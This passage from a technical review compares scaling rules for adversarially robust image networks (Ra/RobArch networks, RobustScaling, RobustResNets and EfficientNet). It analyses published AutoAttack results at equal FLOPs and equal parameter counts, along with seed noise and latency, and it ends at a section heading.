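For the main ImageNet results, Peng and colleagues trained networks of three sizes from scratch with multi-step PGD and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255. In the table, the multiply-adds for ResNet-50 come from Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* (the "ra" in that name is unrelated to the Ra networks). Those for WRN-101-2, an ImageNet ResNet-101 with doubled inner channels, come from MMClassification's *Wide-ResNet*. The others are calculated from the layer sizes, with two groups in the Ra networks.

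| Network | Parameters | Multiply-adds | Clean | AutoAttack | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 4.1G | 63.87% | 34.96% | – |
| Ra ResNet-50 | 26M | 6.2G | 70.17% | 44.14% | +9.18 |
| ResNet-101 | 45M | 7.8G | 67.06% | 39.78% | – |
| Ra ResNet-101 | 46M | 11.2G | 71.88% | 46.26% | +6.48 |
| WRN-101-2 | 127M | 22.8G | 69.30% | 42.00% | – |
| Ra WRN-101-2 | 104M | 25.5G | 73.44% | 48.94% | +6.94 |

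The Ra networks need about 50%, 43% and 12% more multiply-adds than their counterparts, but the extra computation cannot explain the whole improvement. Ra ResNet-50 is 4.4 points more robust than ResNet-101, which needs more FLOPs, and 2.1 points more robust than WRN-101-2, which needs almost four times as many. The gains are also unlikely to be noise, because AutoAttack ran on 5,000 images, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points.

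These gains come from the whole recipe. RobArch includes an intermediate network that has the new shape, stem and squeeze-and-excitation but keeps ReLU. It scored 41.44% under AutoAttack, so those three changes together account for 6.48 of the 9.18 points gained at the smallest size. Neither study gives an AutoAttack result for the new shape alone.

The three Ra networks have the same scores as RobArch-S, -M and -L to two decimals, so the two papers almost certainly report the same trained networks and are not independent evidence. The RobArch versions omit the first batch normalization in each block, a step that rescales a layer's outputs. This change added 0.4 points with fast training but is not in the later list of principles.

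### A range instead of an optimum

Peng and colleagues give a range of ratios, which is a weaker claim than a single best value. At a fixed number of parameters, lowering the ratio from 13.5 to 7.5 increases depth by nearly half and reduces the channels by about 18%, if all stages keep their proportions (calculated here). Under the rule, all shapes in this range are equally good. The rule also allows very different divisions of blocks among stages, because only the average ratio has to fall within the range.

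A network well outside the range can still be more robust than one closer to it. In RobArch, a network with ResNet-50's channels and depths of 1-1-15-1 was a point more robust than ResNet-50, even though its width-depth ratio is about 70, more than twice ResNet-50's.

A more controlled RobArch experiment varied the balance between depth and channels while keeping the stage proportions and the number of parameters nearly constant. The ratios and multiply-adds below are calculated from the published shapes, with channels counted per group as in the Ra networks.

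| Depths | Ratio per group | Multiply-adds | Clean | PGD-10 at 4/255 | PGD-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-4-1 | 73.8 | 7.1G | 54.28% | 29.10% | 11.83% |
| 2-4-7-1 | 32.3 | 8.3G | 57.25% | 31.52% | 13.59% |
| 4-6-10-1 | 17.2 | 9.7G | 57.08% | 32.32% | 14.46% |
| 5-8-13-1 | 12.0 | 9.8G | 57.24% | 33.05% | 15.36% |
| 8-12-20-2 | 6.4 | 10.1G | 57.74% | 33.15% | 14.87% |
| 10-16-26-2 | 4.4 | 10.3G | 61.36% | 27.23% | 5.67% |
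| 20-32-52-4 | 1.6 | 10.5G | 55.76% | 31.31% | 13.03% |

The third, fourth and fifth networks differ by less than a point at 4/255 and need similar amounts of computation, so the results fit a broad range of good ratios better than a single optimum. They also support the preference for deep, narrow networks, at least down to a ratio of about 6.

The lower limit may have more to do with the training method than with the shapes. The network with depths 10-16-26-2 gained clean accuracy but lost most of its robustness at 8/255, a sign of the catastrophic overfitting that can affect single-step training. The still deeper 20-32-52-4 network was largely unaffected. Multi-step training is less prone to this failure, so it might favour lower ratios. In RobArch, Peng and colleagues found that fast and multi-step training ranked networks in the same order, but they compared only three networks, whose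 scores were far apart, and did not test depth against width in that comparison.

### Growth with the budget

The sampled networks all had about 26 million parameters, so the experiment did not test how the best shape changes with size. Holding the ratio constant would make blocks and channels grow at the same rate, but the range allows them to grow at very different rates. With four times the parameters, a designer could stay within the range by multiplying the depth by 2.3 and the channels by 1.3, or by leaving the depth almost unchanged and nearly doubling the channels (calculated here).

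RobArch directly compared ways of enlarging a network, though only in a few steps and with fast training. When the network grew from 26 to 46 million parameters, deepening it gave 42.06% accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255, widening it gave 41.43%, and using larger filters gave 41.00%. When the deepened network grew to 104 million parameters, widening did best at 43.81%, while two deeper versions with adjusted channels reached 43.09% and 42.85%.

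The published ratios of the networks chosen at the three sizes are 9.0, 7.6 and 11.6. All three lie within the range, so the rule is compatible with the change in ratio from each size to the next but could not have predicted either change. The ratios of the Ra networks for CIFAR stay between 10.6 and 12.6 from 27 to 267 million parameters, but Peng and colleagues did not train alternatives with other ratios at those sizes.

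## How the robust rules differ from EfficientNet's, by calculation

EfficientNet's rule, RobustScaling and the width-depth ratio use different units for network shape, so their published constants cannot be compared directly. The rules can be compared on a common scale by calculating from the published network shapes and FLOPs, which is where the figures below come from unless a source is named. These calculations show the shape each rule prescribes, but they do not test which shape is more robust.

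### How fast depth and width grow

Let C be a network's FLOPs. In the EfficientNet rule, each step multiplies C by αβ²γ² = 1.92 and depth by α = 1.2, so depth grows as C^(log 1.2 / log 1.92), or C^0.28. By the same calculation, width grows as C^0.15 and resolution as C^0.21. FLOPs depend on the squares of width and resolution, so those two exponents count double. On a logarithmic scale, 28% of each increase in FLOPs comes from depth, 29% from width and 43% from resolution.

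Neither robust rule changes the resolution, so a fair comparison has to hold it fixed in EfficientNet's rule too. With γ set to 1 and the other constants unchanged, each step multiplies the FLOPs by 1.45, and depth grows as C^0.49 and width as C^0.26. Tan and Le did not propose this version. They chose their constants, 1.2 for depth and 1.1 for width, to go with larger images, and a search at fixed resolution might have found other values. Changing either constant by 0.05 could lower the depth exponent to 0.39 or raise it to 0.65.

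Under RobustScaling, depth and width both grow as the cube root of C, and the published networks follow this closely. From A1 to A4, total depth rises from 35 to 68 blocks and the sum of the widening factors rises from 15 to 30. FLOPs rise by a factor of 8.0 in the WRN versions and 7.7 in the RobustResNets, by the counts in Shihua Huang et al. (2023). Single steps are less regular because of rounding. The depth exponent is 0.24 from A1 to A2 and 0.43 from A2 to A3.

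The table compares these rates with those of three other series. Width here means channels.

| Series | Depth exponent | Width exponent | Resolution exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| EfficientNet, resolution fixed | 0.49 | 0.26 | – |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | 0.50 | 0.23 | – |
| WRN-A1 to WRN-A4 | 0.32 | 0.33 | – |
| Ra WRN-28-10 to Ra WRN-70-16 (CIFAR) | 0.42 | 0.29 | – |
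| Ra ResNet-50 to Ra WRN-101-2 (ImageNet) | 0.22 | 0.41 | – |

The standard WRNs grow almost exactly as EfficientNet's rule prescribes at fixed resolution. RobustScaling adds depth more slowly than either, and two thirds of each increase in FLOPs goes to width. "Deep and narrow" therefore describes the robust rule's starting point. At about 5 GFLOPs, WRN-A1 already has 35 blocks, while WRN-28-10 has 12.

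At RobustScaling's growth rate, eight times the FLOPs would double both the depth and the width of WRN-28-10, a standard network. The result, WRN-52-20, would be shallower and wider than WRN-70-16. The standard series moves towards the robust shape as it grows, but very slowly. At its present rate, it would reach a depth share of 0.7 at roughly 90 times the FLOPs of WRN-70-16.

RobustScaling's two sweeps were too coarse to establish the cube root, but they are some evidence against EfficientNet's split. If the best depth share were 0.70 at 5 GFLOPs and the best depth and width then grew at EfficientNet's fixed-resolution rates, the best depth share would rise to 0.76 at 20 GFLOPs. That shift would be just about visible in the sweep.

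The width-depth ratio does not determine the growth rate either. Peng and colleagues' published networks add depth faster than width on CIFAR and width faster than depth on ImageNet.

### RobustScaling expressed as a width-depth ratio

With RobustScaling's stage splits, stage 1 has 32W₃ channels and stage 2 has 80W₃, and each has 2D₃ blocks. The width-depth ratio leaves out stage 3, so it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{32W_3}{2D_3}+\frac{80W_3}{2D_3}\right)=28\,\frac{W_3}{D_3}\approx 25.5\,\frac{1-r_D}{r_D}$$

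A depth share of 0.7 gives a ratio of 10.9. The exact values for the published networks vary slightly because of rounding:

| Network | Depth share | Stage 1, channels per block | Stage 2, channels per block | Width-depth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 0.29 | 40.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| WRN-70-16 | 0.41 | 23.3 | 46.5 | 34.9 |
| WRN-A1 | 0.70 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 10.9 |
| WRN-A2 | 0.68 | 6.6 | 16.9 | 11.8 |
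| WRN-A3 | 0.70 | 5.8 | 16.0 | 10.9 |
| WRN-A4 | 0.69 | 5.9 | 16.0 | 11.0 |

All four WRN-A networks fall inside the range of 7.5 to 13.5 that Peng and colleagues found on ImageNet, and the standard networks are far outside it. This gives RobustScaling some independent support, because the two groups used different datasets, numbers of stages, training methods and attacks, and one held FLOPs fixed while the other held parameters fixed. Peng and colleagues knew of the earlier CIFAR work, including RobustScaling, but they took the limits of the range from their own sample.

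The units are also roughly comparable, because a given number of channels means a similar amount of computation in both kinds of block. ResNet-50's bottleneck block has about 17c² parameters when its 3 by 3 convolution has c channels, and the basic WRN block has 18c².

However, the agreement is looser than it appears. With RobustScaling's splits, the ImageNet range corresponds to depth shares from 0.65 to 0.77, and a peak placed at random in the interval that the sweep covered would have about an 18% chance of landing there. The four networks are not independent confirmations, because a fixed depth share gives nearly the same ratio at every size. The average also hides a large difference between the stages, since stage 1 is below the range and stage 2 is above it in every WRN-A network.

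How one counts channels matters even more. If the range is in channels per group, as the published Ra ResNet shapes seem to be, it becomes 15 to 27 in full channels. The WRN-A networks fall below this range, which corresponds to depth shares of 0.49 to 0.63.

The RobustResNets fit the doubled range but not the published one, the opposite of the WRN-A networks. Their ratios are about 22 to 24, twice those of the WRN-A networks, based on the channel counts in the 2022 version of the paper by Shihua Huang et al., with the probable misprint for A1 corrected. Counting per group lowers the ratios to between 5 and 6, which is too low. No way of counting puts both the WRN-A networks and the RobustResNets inside the range.

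The conversion also works poorly in the other direction. The four Ra networks built from WRN blocks have width-depth ratios of 10.6 to 12.6, similar to those of the WRN-A networks, but their depth shares are only 0.57 to 0.64. Ra WRN-28-10, for example, has depths 14-16-3 and a widening factor of 8 in every stage. Its wide, short third stage lowers the depth share but does not affect the ratio. The two rules are therefore more similar for the early stages of a CIFAR network than for the last.

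The ImageNet result therefore supports the general preference for deep, narrow networks but adds little evidence for a depth share of exactly 0.7.

### What each rule prescribes for eight times the compute

The table shows how each rule would enlarge a network to eight times its FLOPs. The two extremes for the width-depth ratio apply if the network moves from one end of the range to the other and all stages keep their proportions.

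| Rule | Depth | Channels | Image side | Last stage's share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | × 1.8 | × 1.4 | × 1.6 | as in the baseline |
| EfficientNet, resolution fixed | × 2.8 | × 1.7 | unchanged | as in the baseline |
| RobustScaling | × 2.0 | × 2.0 | unchanged | one fifth |
| Width-depth ratio | × 1.4 to × 3.0 | × 2.4 to × 1.6 | unchanged | not set |

A network can grow at either RobustScaling's rates or EfficientNet's fixed-resolution rates and stay within the allowed range of width-depth ratios, at least for a while. A network that starts at the top of the range and grows at EfficientNet's fixed-resolution rates would leave the range only after its compute had increased about twelvefold.

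The rules also need different inputs. EfficientNet's rule starts from a baseline network and keeps its proportions between stages, so any flaws in those proportions carry over to the scaled network. RobustScaling needs only a budget. The width-depth ratio can only be used to rule out shapes.

This affects the last stage in particular. In EfficientNet-B0, five of the 16 blocks output 7-by-7 maps, the smallest in the network, and larger versions keep roughly that share, which is close to the one third in a standard WRN. RobustScaling also enlarges every stage by the same factor, apart from rounding, so here too it differs in its starting shape. It starts with a fifth of its blocks in the last stage, where the widening factor is 40% of stage 2's.

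Peng and colleagues had to choose the last stage separately for each network. All three of their ImageNet networks have a single block in that stage. On CIFAR, the last stage grows from 2 of 30 blocks in the smallest Ra WRN to 10 of 71 in the largest, or from about 7% of the depth to 14%.

### Whether to enlarge the images

EfficientNet's rule devotes more of its growth in FLOPs to resolution than to either depth or width, and the robust rules devote none. An experiment in the supplementary materials of Shihua Huang et al. (2023) seems to justify keeping resolution fixed for CIFAR. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 64, 96 and 128 pixels a side, and also enlarged Tiny-ImageNet images, which start at 64. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was consistently lower on the enlarged images, under both AutoAttack and weaker attacks.

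The larger images made the networks less robust despite requiring more computation. On CIFAR, 64-pixel images roughly quadruple the FLOPs. The networks halved the resolution in their first block for the two larger sizes, so they used about 2.3 times the original FLOPs at 96 pixels and four times at 128.

Still, the experiment compared filter sizes from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and kept the networks' depth and width fixed, so it did not test compound scaling. Larger filters began to help noticeably at 128 pixels, especially on Tiny-ImageNet, which fits Tan and Le's argument for adding layers when images grow. A network that gained depth and width along with resolution might have lost less.

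Upsampling also gives the attacker more pixels to change without adding detail to the image. In principle this need not reduce robustness. If upsampling copies each pixel, a network can average the copies to recover the original image, and the averaged perturbation still stays within the limit. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that adversarial training achieves roughly this. Its experiments copied CIFAR-10 pixels to produce images of up to 256 pixels a side, and PGD training gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability at every size. The loss that Shihua Huang et al. found may therefore come from their networks or training settings rather than from resolution itself.

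Higher resolution can help when the images contain real detail at that resolution. The 2018 experiments also compared larger images with shrunken copies, and PGD training gave much better trade-offs on the originals. Xie and colleagues likewise found that larger ImageNet photographs improved robust accuracy, although less than extra depth did for the same computation.

A more recent paper, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), does report that adversarial examples become steadily easier to craft as images grow. On the VegSeed dataset, the mean squared perturbation in untargeted attacks, which only need to cause some error, fell about fifteenfold between 64 and 400 pixels a side. On Food-30, it fell between five- and sixfold. The scaling rules were tested under a per-pixel limit rather than by mean squared error, so these figures do not translate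 into robust accuracy at 4/255 or 8/255.

Keeping CIFAR images at 32 by 32 pixels is reasonable because enlarging them takes more computation and adds no information. The upsampling result is a poor reason to fix the resolution on ImageNet, where larger images contain more detail. Neither RobustScaling nor the width-depth ratio specifies how much of an ImageNet computation budget should go to resolution.

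## Tests at equal FLOPs and equal parameter counts

The tests in this section compare networks built with a scaling rule to standard networks, first at equal FLOPs and then at equal parameter counts. All robust accuracies here are for CIFAR networks at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

### Scaling with the ordinary block

To test RobustScaling by itself, Shihua Huang et al. (2023) trained the WRN-A networks and the standard WRNs with the 100-epoch TRADES recipe and compared them under CW-40. The WRN-A scores appear only as points on a plot, so the values given here are estimates. According to the 2022 version of the paper, WRN-A1 is more robust than WRN-70-16 (54.5%) and about as robust as WRN-34-R (54.8%). It therefore scores about 1.5 points higher than WRN-28-10 (53.2%), which has nearly the same FLOPs and twice the parameters. For the largest networks, a label on the plot gives a gap of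 1.8 points, apparently between WRN-A4 and WRN-70-16, which would put WRN-A4 at about 56.3%.

The rule improves ordinary WRNs by roughly 1.5 to 2 points at equal FLOPs. The supplement reports a gain of about 2.5 points under AutoAttack but gives no AutoAttack scores for individual WRN-A networks.

The paper also presents this result as a saving, since WRN-A1 beats WRN-70-16 with one eighth of the FLOPs and one fourteenth of the parameters. These ratios are large mainly because standard WRNs gain so little from size under this recipe. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 takes 7.5 times the FLOPs and adds only 1.4 points under CW-40. Any change that made WRN-28-10 1.4 points more robust without adding FLOPs would therefore match WRN-70-16 with less than one seventh of the FLOPs.

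Shihua Huang et al. also compared RobustScaling with what they call scaling by depth alone and by width alone. These names are misleading because both depth and width grow from one network to the next in each series. The networks are standard WRNs with some blocks or channels moved out of the last stage. The smallest "depth" network has depths 5-5-2 and a widening factor of 10, so it has 12 blocks, as WRN-28-10 does. The smallest "width" network has widening factors 11-13-6, which add up to 30, as they do in WRN-28-10. The larger networks in both series follow the same pattern.

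The comparison therefore shows what the stage splits achieve without a change in the balance between depth and width. The depth version has the same FLOPs as WRN-28-10 and the width version about 9% more, and each has about 24 million parameters instead of 36.5 million (calculated here). RobustScaling led the depth version by about two points and the width version by about one, and WRN-A1 scored about 54.7%. This means the depth version was no better than WRN-28-10, and the width version was about half a point better. These rounded figures suggest that most of WRN-A1's gain comes from being deeper and narrower. Moving capacity out of the last stage mainly saved parameters. With the plain loss, Hanxun Huang et al. (2021) had found a larger benefit from moving blocks, 1.5 points under PGD-20 for depths 7-7-1.

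### RobustResNets at equal FLOPs

Shihua Huang et al. tested the RobustResNets with AutoAttack. The table pairs each with the standard WRN closest to it in FLOPs. All networks had the same TRADES training, and the scores are averages of three runs.

| Networks | Multiply-adds | Parameters | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Gain | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 / A1 | 5.20G / 5.11G | 36.5M / 19.2M | 51.66% / 54.42% | +2.76 | 25.26% / 26.75% | +1.49 |
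| WRN-34-12 / A2 | 9.60G / 10.8G | 66.5M / 39.0M | 51.97% / 55.49% | +3.52 | 25.47% / 27.68% | +2.21 |
| WRN-46-14 / A3 | 18.6G / 19.9G | 128M / 75.9M | 52.63% / 55.84% | +3.21 | 26.28% / 28.48% | +2.20 |
| WRN-70-16 / A4 | 38.8G / 39.4G | 267M / 147M | 52.80% / 56.29% | +3.49 | 26.12% / 29.00% | +2.88 |

RobustResNet-A2 and -A3 use 12% and 7% more FLOPs than their counterparts, but this accounts for at most about 0.1 points of their gains on CIFAR-10 (calculated here), since doubling the FLOPs of a standard WRN adds about 0.4 points. Clean accuracy also rises, by 0.8 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.0 to 4.7 points on CIFAR-100.

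A standard WRN is a weak baseline, though. AdvRush, a design found by automated search, scores 52.90% on CIFAR-10 with 4.97 GFLOPs and 32.6 million parameters. RobustResNet-A1 leads it by 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 over the WRN. On CIFAR-100, the best competing model at this size is RACL, also found by automated search, and RobustResNet-A1 leads it by 1.1 points.

Shihua Huang et al. repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with two other losses but tested those networks only with PGD-20 and CW-40. With the plain cross-entropy loss, the gains under CW-40 were 4.7 to 7.3 points. The 7.3 is doubtful because it depends on WRN-70-16's score of 50.5%, which is 2.4 points below that of the smaller WRN-46-14, even though WRN-70-16 did better under PGD-20. With MART, a loss that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies, the gains for A2 to A4 were 2.2 to 3.2 points.

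The MART result for A1 looks like a copying error. Its two scores, 59.34% and 54.42%, match two neighbouring entries for A1 in the TRADES table, which are its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### The same networks at equal parameter counts

Each RobustResNet has roughly as many parameters as the standard WRN one size smaller. RobustResNet-A2 has 39.0 million parameters and WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million, and A2's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is 3.8 points higher. A3's is 3.9 points higher than WRN-34-12's, and A4's is 3.7 points higher than WRN-46-14's. In all three pairs, the RobustResNet needs about 2.1 times the FLOPs and has 7% to 15% more parameters.

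The RobustResNets outperform the WRNs whether the models are matched by FLOPs or by parameter count. Matching parameter counts instead of FLOPs increases their lead over a given WRN by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

For WRN-34-R (68.1 million parameters, 19.1 GFLOPs) the choice matters much more. Shihua Huang et al. trained it alongside the standard networks:

| Comparison with WRN-34-R | Parameters | Multiply-adds | Gain, CIFAR-10 | Gain, CIFAR-100 |
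|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 (equal parameters) | 66.5M | 9.60G | +1.26 | +0.84 |
| WRN-46-14 (equal FLOPs) | 128M | 18.6G | +0.60 | +0.03 |

At equal FLOPs, WRN-34-R loses about half of its advantage under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and all of it on CIFAR-100. It still has half the parameters of WRN-46-14, so it remains the better choice when memory for the weights is the limit. For adversarial training, where computation is usually the limit, it is barely better than an ordinary WRN.

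In their own comparison, Hanxun Huang et al. matched only parameter counts. WRN-34-R beat WRN-34-12 under AutoAttack by 0.85 points with the plain loss, 1.63 with TRADES and 1.27 with MART, but used twice the FLOPs in each case. They had dropped the combined depth and width settings partly because of the extra computation, but did not apply the same standard to WRN-34-R.

### How much of the gain comes from the block

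Shihua Huang et al. tested the redesigned block in the standard WRN-70-16 layout. Comparing this network with the WRN-A networks can separate the effect of the block from that of the scaling rule at about 40 GFLOPs. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under CW-40. The WRN-A4 score is the estimate from the plot label.

| | Standard layout | RobustScaling layout |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary block | 54.5% (267M parameters) | about 56.3% (147M) |
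| Redesigned block | 57.8% (270M) | 57.9% (147M) |

The scaling rule adds about 1.8 points to a network of ordinary blocks but only 0.1 to a network of redesigned blocks, compared with 3.3 points from the redesigned block itself. Under PGD-20, the network with the redesigned block and the standard layout scores 60.48%, slightly above RobustResNet-A4's 60.26%. On CIFAR-100, the rule adds 0.1 points under CW-40, 0.4 under PGD-20 and 1.4 to clean accuracy.

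At this size, then, nearly all of RobustResNet-A4's robustness comes from the block. The scaling rule reduces the number of parameters by 46%, which is a real benefit but not the improvement in robustness that the comparison with WRN-70-16 seems to show.

The gains reported in the supplement's summary follow a similar pattern. Under AutoAttack, they are about 3 points from the block alone, about 2.5 from scaling alone and "3.5+" from both together. If the two improvements were independent, they would add up to about 5.5.

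One possible reason is that both changes make the network deeper. The longest path through the redesigned block has at least nine convolutions, compared with two in the ordinary block. A network with 33 redesigned blocks is therefore much deeper than WRN-70-16, but the depth share does not reflect this because it counts blocks. If so, the best depth share for the redesigned block should be lower than 0.7. A second sweep with that block would show whether it is.

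The overlap seems to be smaller in small networks. According to a label on another plot, the redesigned block matches WRN-70-16 with one seventh of the parameters. Of the four sizes in that plot, only the one with the layout of WRN-28-10 is small enough, so it should score about 54.5% under CW-40. RobustResNet-A1 scores 55.7% with the same FLOPs, so the rule would account for about 1.2 points. This is a rough reading of a plot, but it suggests that the rule improves robustness at 5 GFLOPs and no longer does by 40 GFLOPs.

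### Stronger training

All these comparisons use a fairly weak recipe. Shihua Huang et al. also trained three RobustResNets with their 400-epoch recipe and CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a piece of one training image into another. In a further test, they added 500,000 external images. They compared the resulting AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 with those credited to other researchers, who had trained standard WRNs with similar methods.

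| Training | Standard WRN | RobustResNet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | WRN-28-10: 51.66% | A1: 54.42% | +2.76 |
| 400 epochs | WRN-28-10: 57.50% | A1: 59.39% | +1.89 |
| With 500,000 extra images | WRN-28-10: 62.80% | A1: 63.70% | +0.90 |
| 100 epochs | WRN-70-16: 52.80% | A4: 56.29% | +3.49 |
| 400 epochs | WRN-70-16: 60.07% | A4: 61.10% | +1.03 |

The advantage is smaller with the long recipe at both sizes, and it shrinks more for the larger network. A lower error rate leaves less room for improvement, but that explains only a small part of the decline. RobustResNet-A4 makes 7.4% fewer errors under attack than WRN-70-16 with the short recipe, and 2.6% fewer with the long one (calculated here).

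The savings also shrink with the long recipe. RobustResNet-A1 beat WRN-70-16 by 1.6 points with the short recipe, but falls 0.7 points short of it with the long one. Matching WRN-70-16 then takes RobustResNet-A2, which scores 60.00% and still needs less than a third of the FLOPs and about a seventh of the parameters. The savings shrink because standard WRNs benefit much more from size when the training is better. Each doubling of FLOPs between WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 adds 0.9 points with the long recipe, compared with 0.4 with the short one (calculated here).

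These results also weigh against the paper's claim that architecture can affect robustness as much as the training method or more. Better training without extra data raises the robustness of WRN-28-10 by 5.8 points and of WRN-70-16 by 7.3 points. Switching to a RobustResNet with the short recipe gives gains of 2.8 and 3.5 points, respectively.

(The supplement's text gives RobustResNet-A4 "39.4M parameters" in this comparison. This is a slip: its table lists 147 million parameters and 39.4 GFLOPs.)

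The two sides of this comparison come from different research groups, so small differences in the training recipe could account for part of a one-point gap in either direction. Hanxun Huang et al. trained both of their networks themselves, and their results show the same pattern. WRN-34-R led WRN-34-12 by 1.63 points with TRADES but by only 0.60 after longer training with 500,000 extra images. The extra data also removed robust overfitting. With TRADES, WRN-34-12 lost 3.4 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training and WRN-34-R lost 2.6, but with the extra images neither lost more than 0.1. Some of the advantage of a thin last stage may therefore have been resistance to overfitting, which matters less with more data.

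### Ra networks on CIFAR

Peng and colleagues also applied their ImageNet recipe to CIFAR. Their Ra WRNs use ordinary two-convolution blocks and are deeper and narrower than the standard networks they are named after, with the same number of parameters. They also include the recipe's other changes, so they differ from the standard networks in more than scaling.

Peng and colleagues give no FLOPs for these networks. Assuming the three stages use the usual resolutions, the published shapes imply that the Ra networks need 1.6 to 1.9 times as many multiply-adds as their counterparts. The table gives the gains on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the plain loss and with a stronger recipe that adds a million synthetic images from a diffusion model. The last column gives the estimated gain over a standard WRN with the same FLOPs, whose score is interpolated from those of the standard networks (extrapolated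 for the largest).

| Network | Multiply-adds, standard / Ra | Gain, plain loss | Standard / Ra with 1M synthetic images | Gain | Estimated gain at equal FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 5.2G / 9.8G | +3.51 | 61.66% / 65.11% | +3.45 | +2.3 |
| WRN-34-12 | 9.6G / 16.2G | +2.43 | 62.83% / 65.71% | +2.88 | +2.1 |
| WRN-70-16 | 38.8G / 60.5G | +1.94 | 65.02% / 66.33% | +1.31 | +0.6 |

With synthetic images, the gains remain after correcting for FLOPs at the two smaller sizes. Ra WRN-28-10 is as robust as the standard WRN-70-16 (65.11% against 65.02%) with a quarter of the FLOPs and a seventh of the parameters. At the largest size, little of the gain may remain. When Peng and colleagues increased the synthetic images to 50 million, which they had enough compute to do only for WRN-70-16, the gain fell to 0.38 points (71.07% against 70.69%). The gain measured with PGD-20 was still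 1.39 points, which overstates the advantage almost fourfold. The gains on CIFAR-100 with a million images also shrink as the models get larger, from 2.98 to 2.06 and then 0.96 points.

With TRADES and no extra images, however, Ra WRN-28-10 gained only 0.31 points on CIFAR-10, and with MART it gained 0.51. The TRADES result fits neither rule well. It comes closest to an independent test of a deep, narrow WRN under the recipe that produced RobustScaling, and the two groups' baselines for WRN-28-10 are similar (51.79% and 51.66%). Ra WRN-28-10 scored 52.10% with about 9.8 GFLOPs, while the standard WRN-34-12 scored 51.97% with 9.6 GFLOPs in Shihua Huang et al.'s experiments, so the gain at equal FLOPs is practically zero.

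The changes other than scaling may be hiding a benefit from the shape. In the experiments of Shihua Huang et al., ordinary squeeze-and-excitation hurt performance on CIFAR-10, and SiLU helped clearly only with longer training, which could explain why the Ra networks gain so much more with synthetic images. The designs also differ in stage 3, where the Ra networks keep the same widening factor while RobustScaling cuts it to less than half. Peng and colleagues isolated the effect of the new shape only on ImageNet, so their CIFAR results show that the whole recipe can work but not how much the width-depth ratio contributes.

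Peng and colleagues report that, with the plain loss, Ra WRN-34-12 is 1.75 points more robust than WRN-34-R, with nearly the same number of parameters and about 15% fewer FLOPs. However, they took the score for WRN-34-R from Hanxun Huang et al. instead of training the model again. Peng and colleagues also describe Ra WRN-22-10, which scores 51.71% under AutoAttack, as being on par with AdvRush, for which they list 52.08%. Shihua Huang et al. list 52.90% for the same AdvRush configuration, which would put Ra WRN-22-10 more than a point behind.

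### Random seeds and shared settings

The main gains of the RobustResNets are too large to be chance. Over three runs with different random seeds, the standard WRNs' AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 had standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.29 points. If the RobustResNets vary as much, the difference between two averages has a standard error of at most about 0.24 points (calculated here). The main gains are at least 2.8 points. The 0.1-point gain from adding the rule to the redesigned block at 40 GFLOPs could easily be chance.

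Neither group reports the spread across retraining runs for the strongest recipes. The CIFAR-10 test set adds further noise because it has only 10,000 images. If two networks disagreed on one test image in ten, sampling alone would give the difference in their accuracy a standard error of about 0.3 points (calculated here). The gain of 0.38 points with 50 million synthetic images is therefore compatible with no gain.

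It is harder to tell whether the training settings favour one shape, because repeated runs cannot reveal this. Shihua Huang et al. used the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay for every network in the main comparison. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) found that two slightly different sets of basic settings could change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5%, more than any gain from scaling in this section. Sharing the settings prevents one network from winning merely because it was tuned better, but the settings may still suit some networks more than others. WRN-70-16 has almost twice the parameters of RobustResNet-A4 and might need stronger weight decay. Shihua Huang et al. tried three values of weight decay, but only to compare activation functions. Tuning it separately for a standard WRN and a WRN-A network of the same FLOPs would help check for this bias and would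 need only a few training runs per network.

### Latency and training time

Networks with equal FLOPs can differ in speed, and the robust networks here are probably considerably slower. Latency, the time needed to classify one image, depends heavily on how many layers must run in sequence. WRN-28-10 has 25 convolutions in sequence, WRN-A1 has 71, and the longest path through RobustResNet-A1 has more than 300 (calculated here). Most of these are small, so a graphics processor will often run below full capacity because it must finish one before starting the next.

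Training time is also a concern. Dollár and colleagues prefer to measure a network's size by the number of values its convolutions output. By that measure, RobustResNet-A1 is about seven times as large as WRN-28-10 (calculated here), a much bigger gap than for WRN-A1. The redesigned block has many more channels for the same FLOPs, and training has to keep most of their outputs in memory to compute the gradients. The slowdown depends on the hardware and the implementation, but with a sevenfold difference, RobustResNet-A1 is unlikely to train as fast as WRN-28-10.

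At 40 GFLOPs, applying the scaling rule to the redesigned block gives RobustResNet-A4. It has 46% fewer parameters than a network with the same block in the standard layout, and nearly identical robustness. However, its convolutions output about 1.6 times as many values (calculated here), so it probably runs more slowly and needs more memory during training.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* compares two networks with standard blocks, WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, at equal training time. Their depth shares are 0.32 and 0.17, so the deeper network's advantage supports moderate deepening but provides no evidence about networks near 0.7. Nobody has yet compared a RobustResNet or an Ra network with a standard WRN trained for the same number of GPU hours. The gains could shrink further in that comparison, because the time saved with a standard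 WRN could go toward more epochs or a larger network. This matters most for large networks with strong training, where the gains are already down to about a point or less.

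## Scaling laws, benchmark records and later searches

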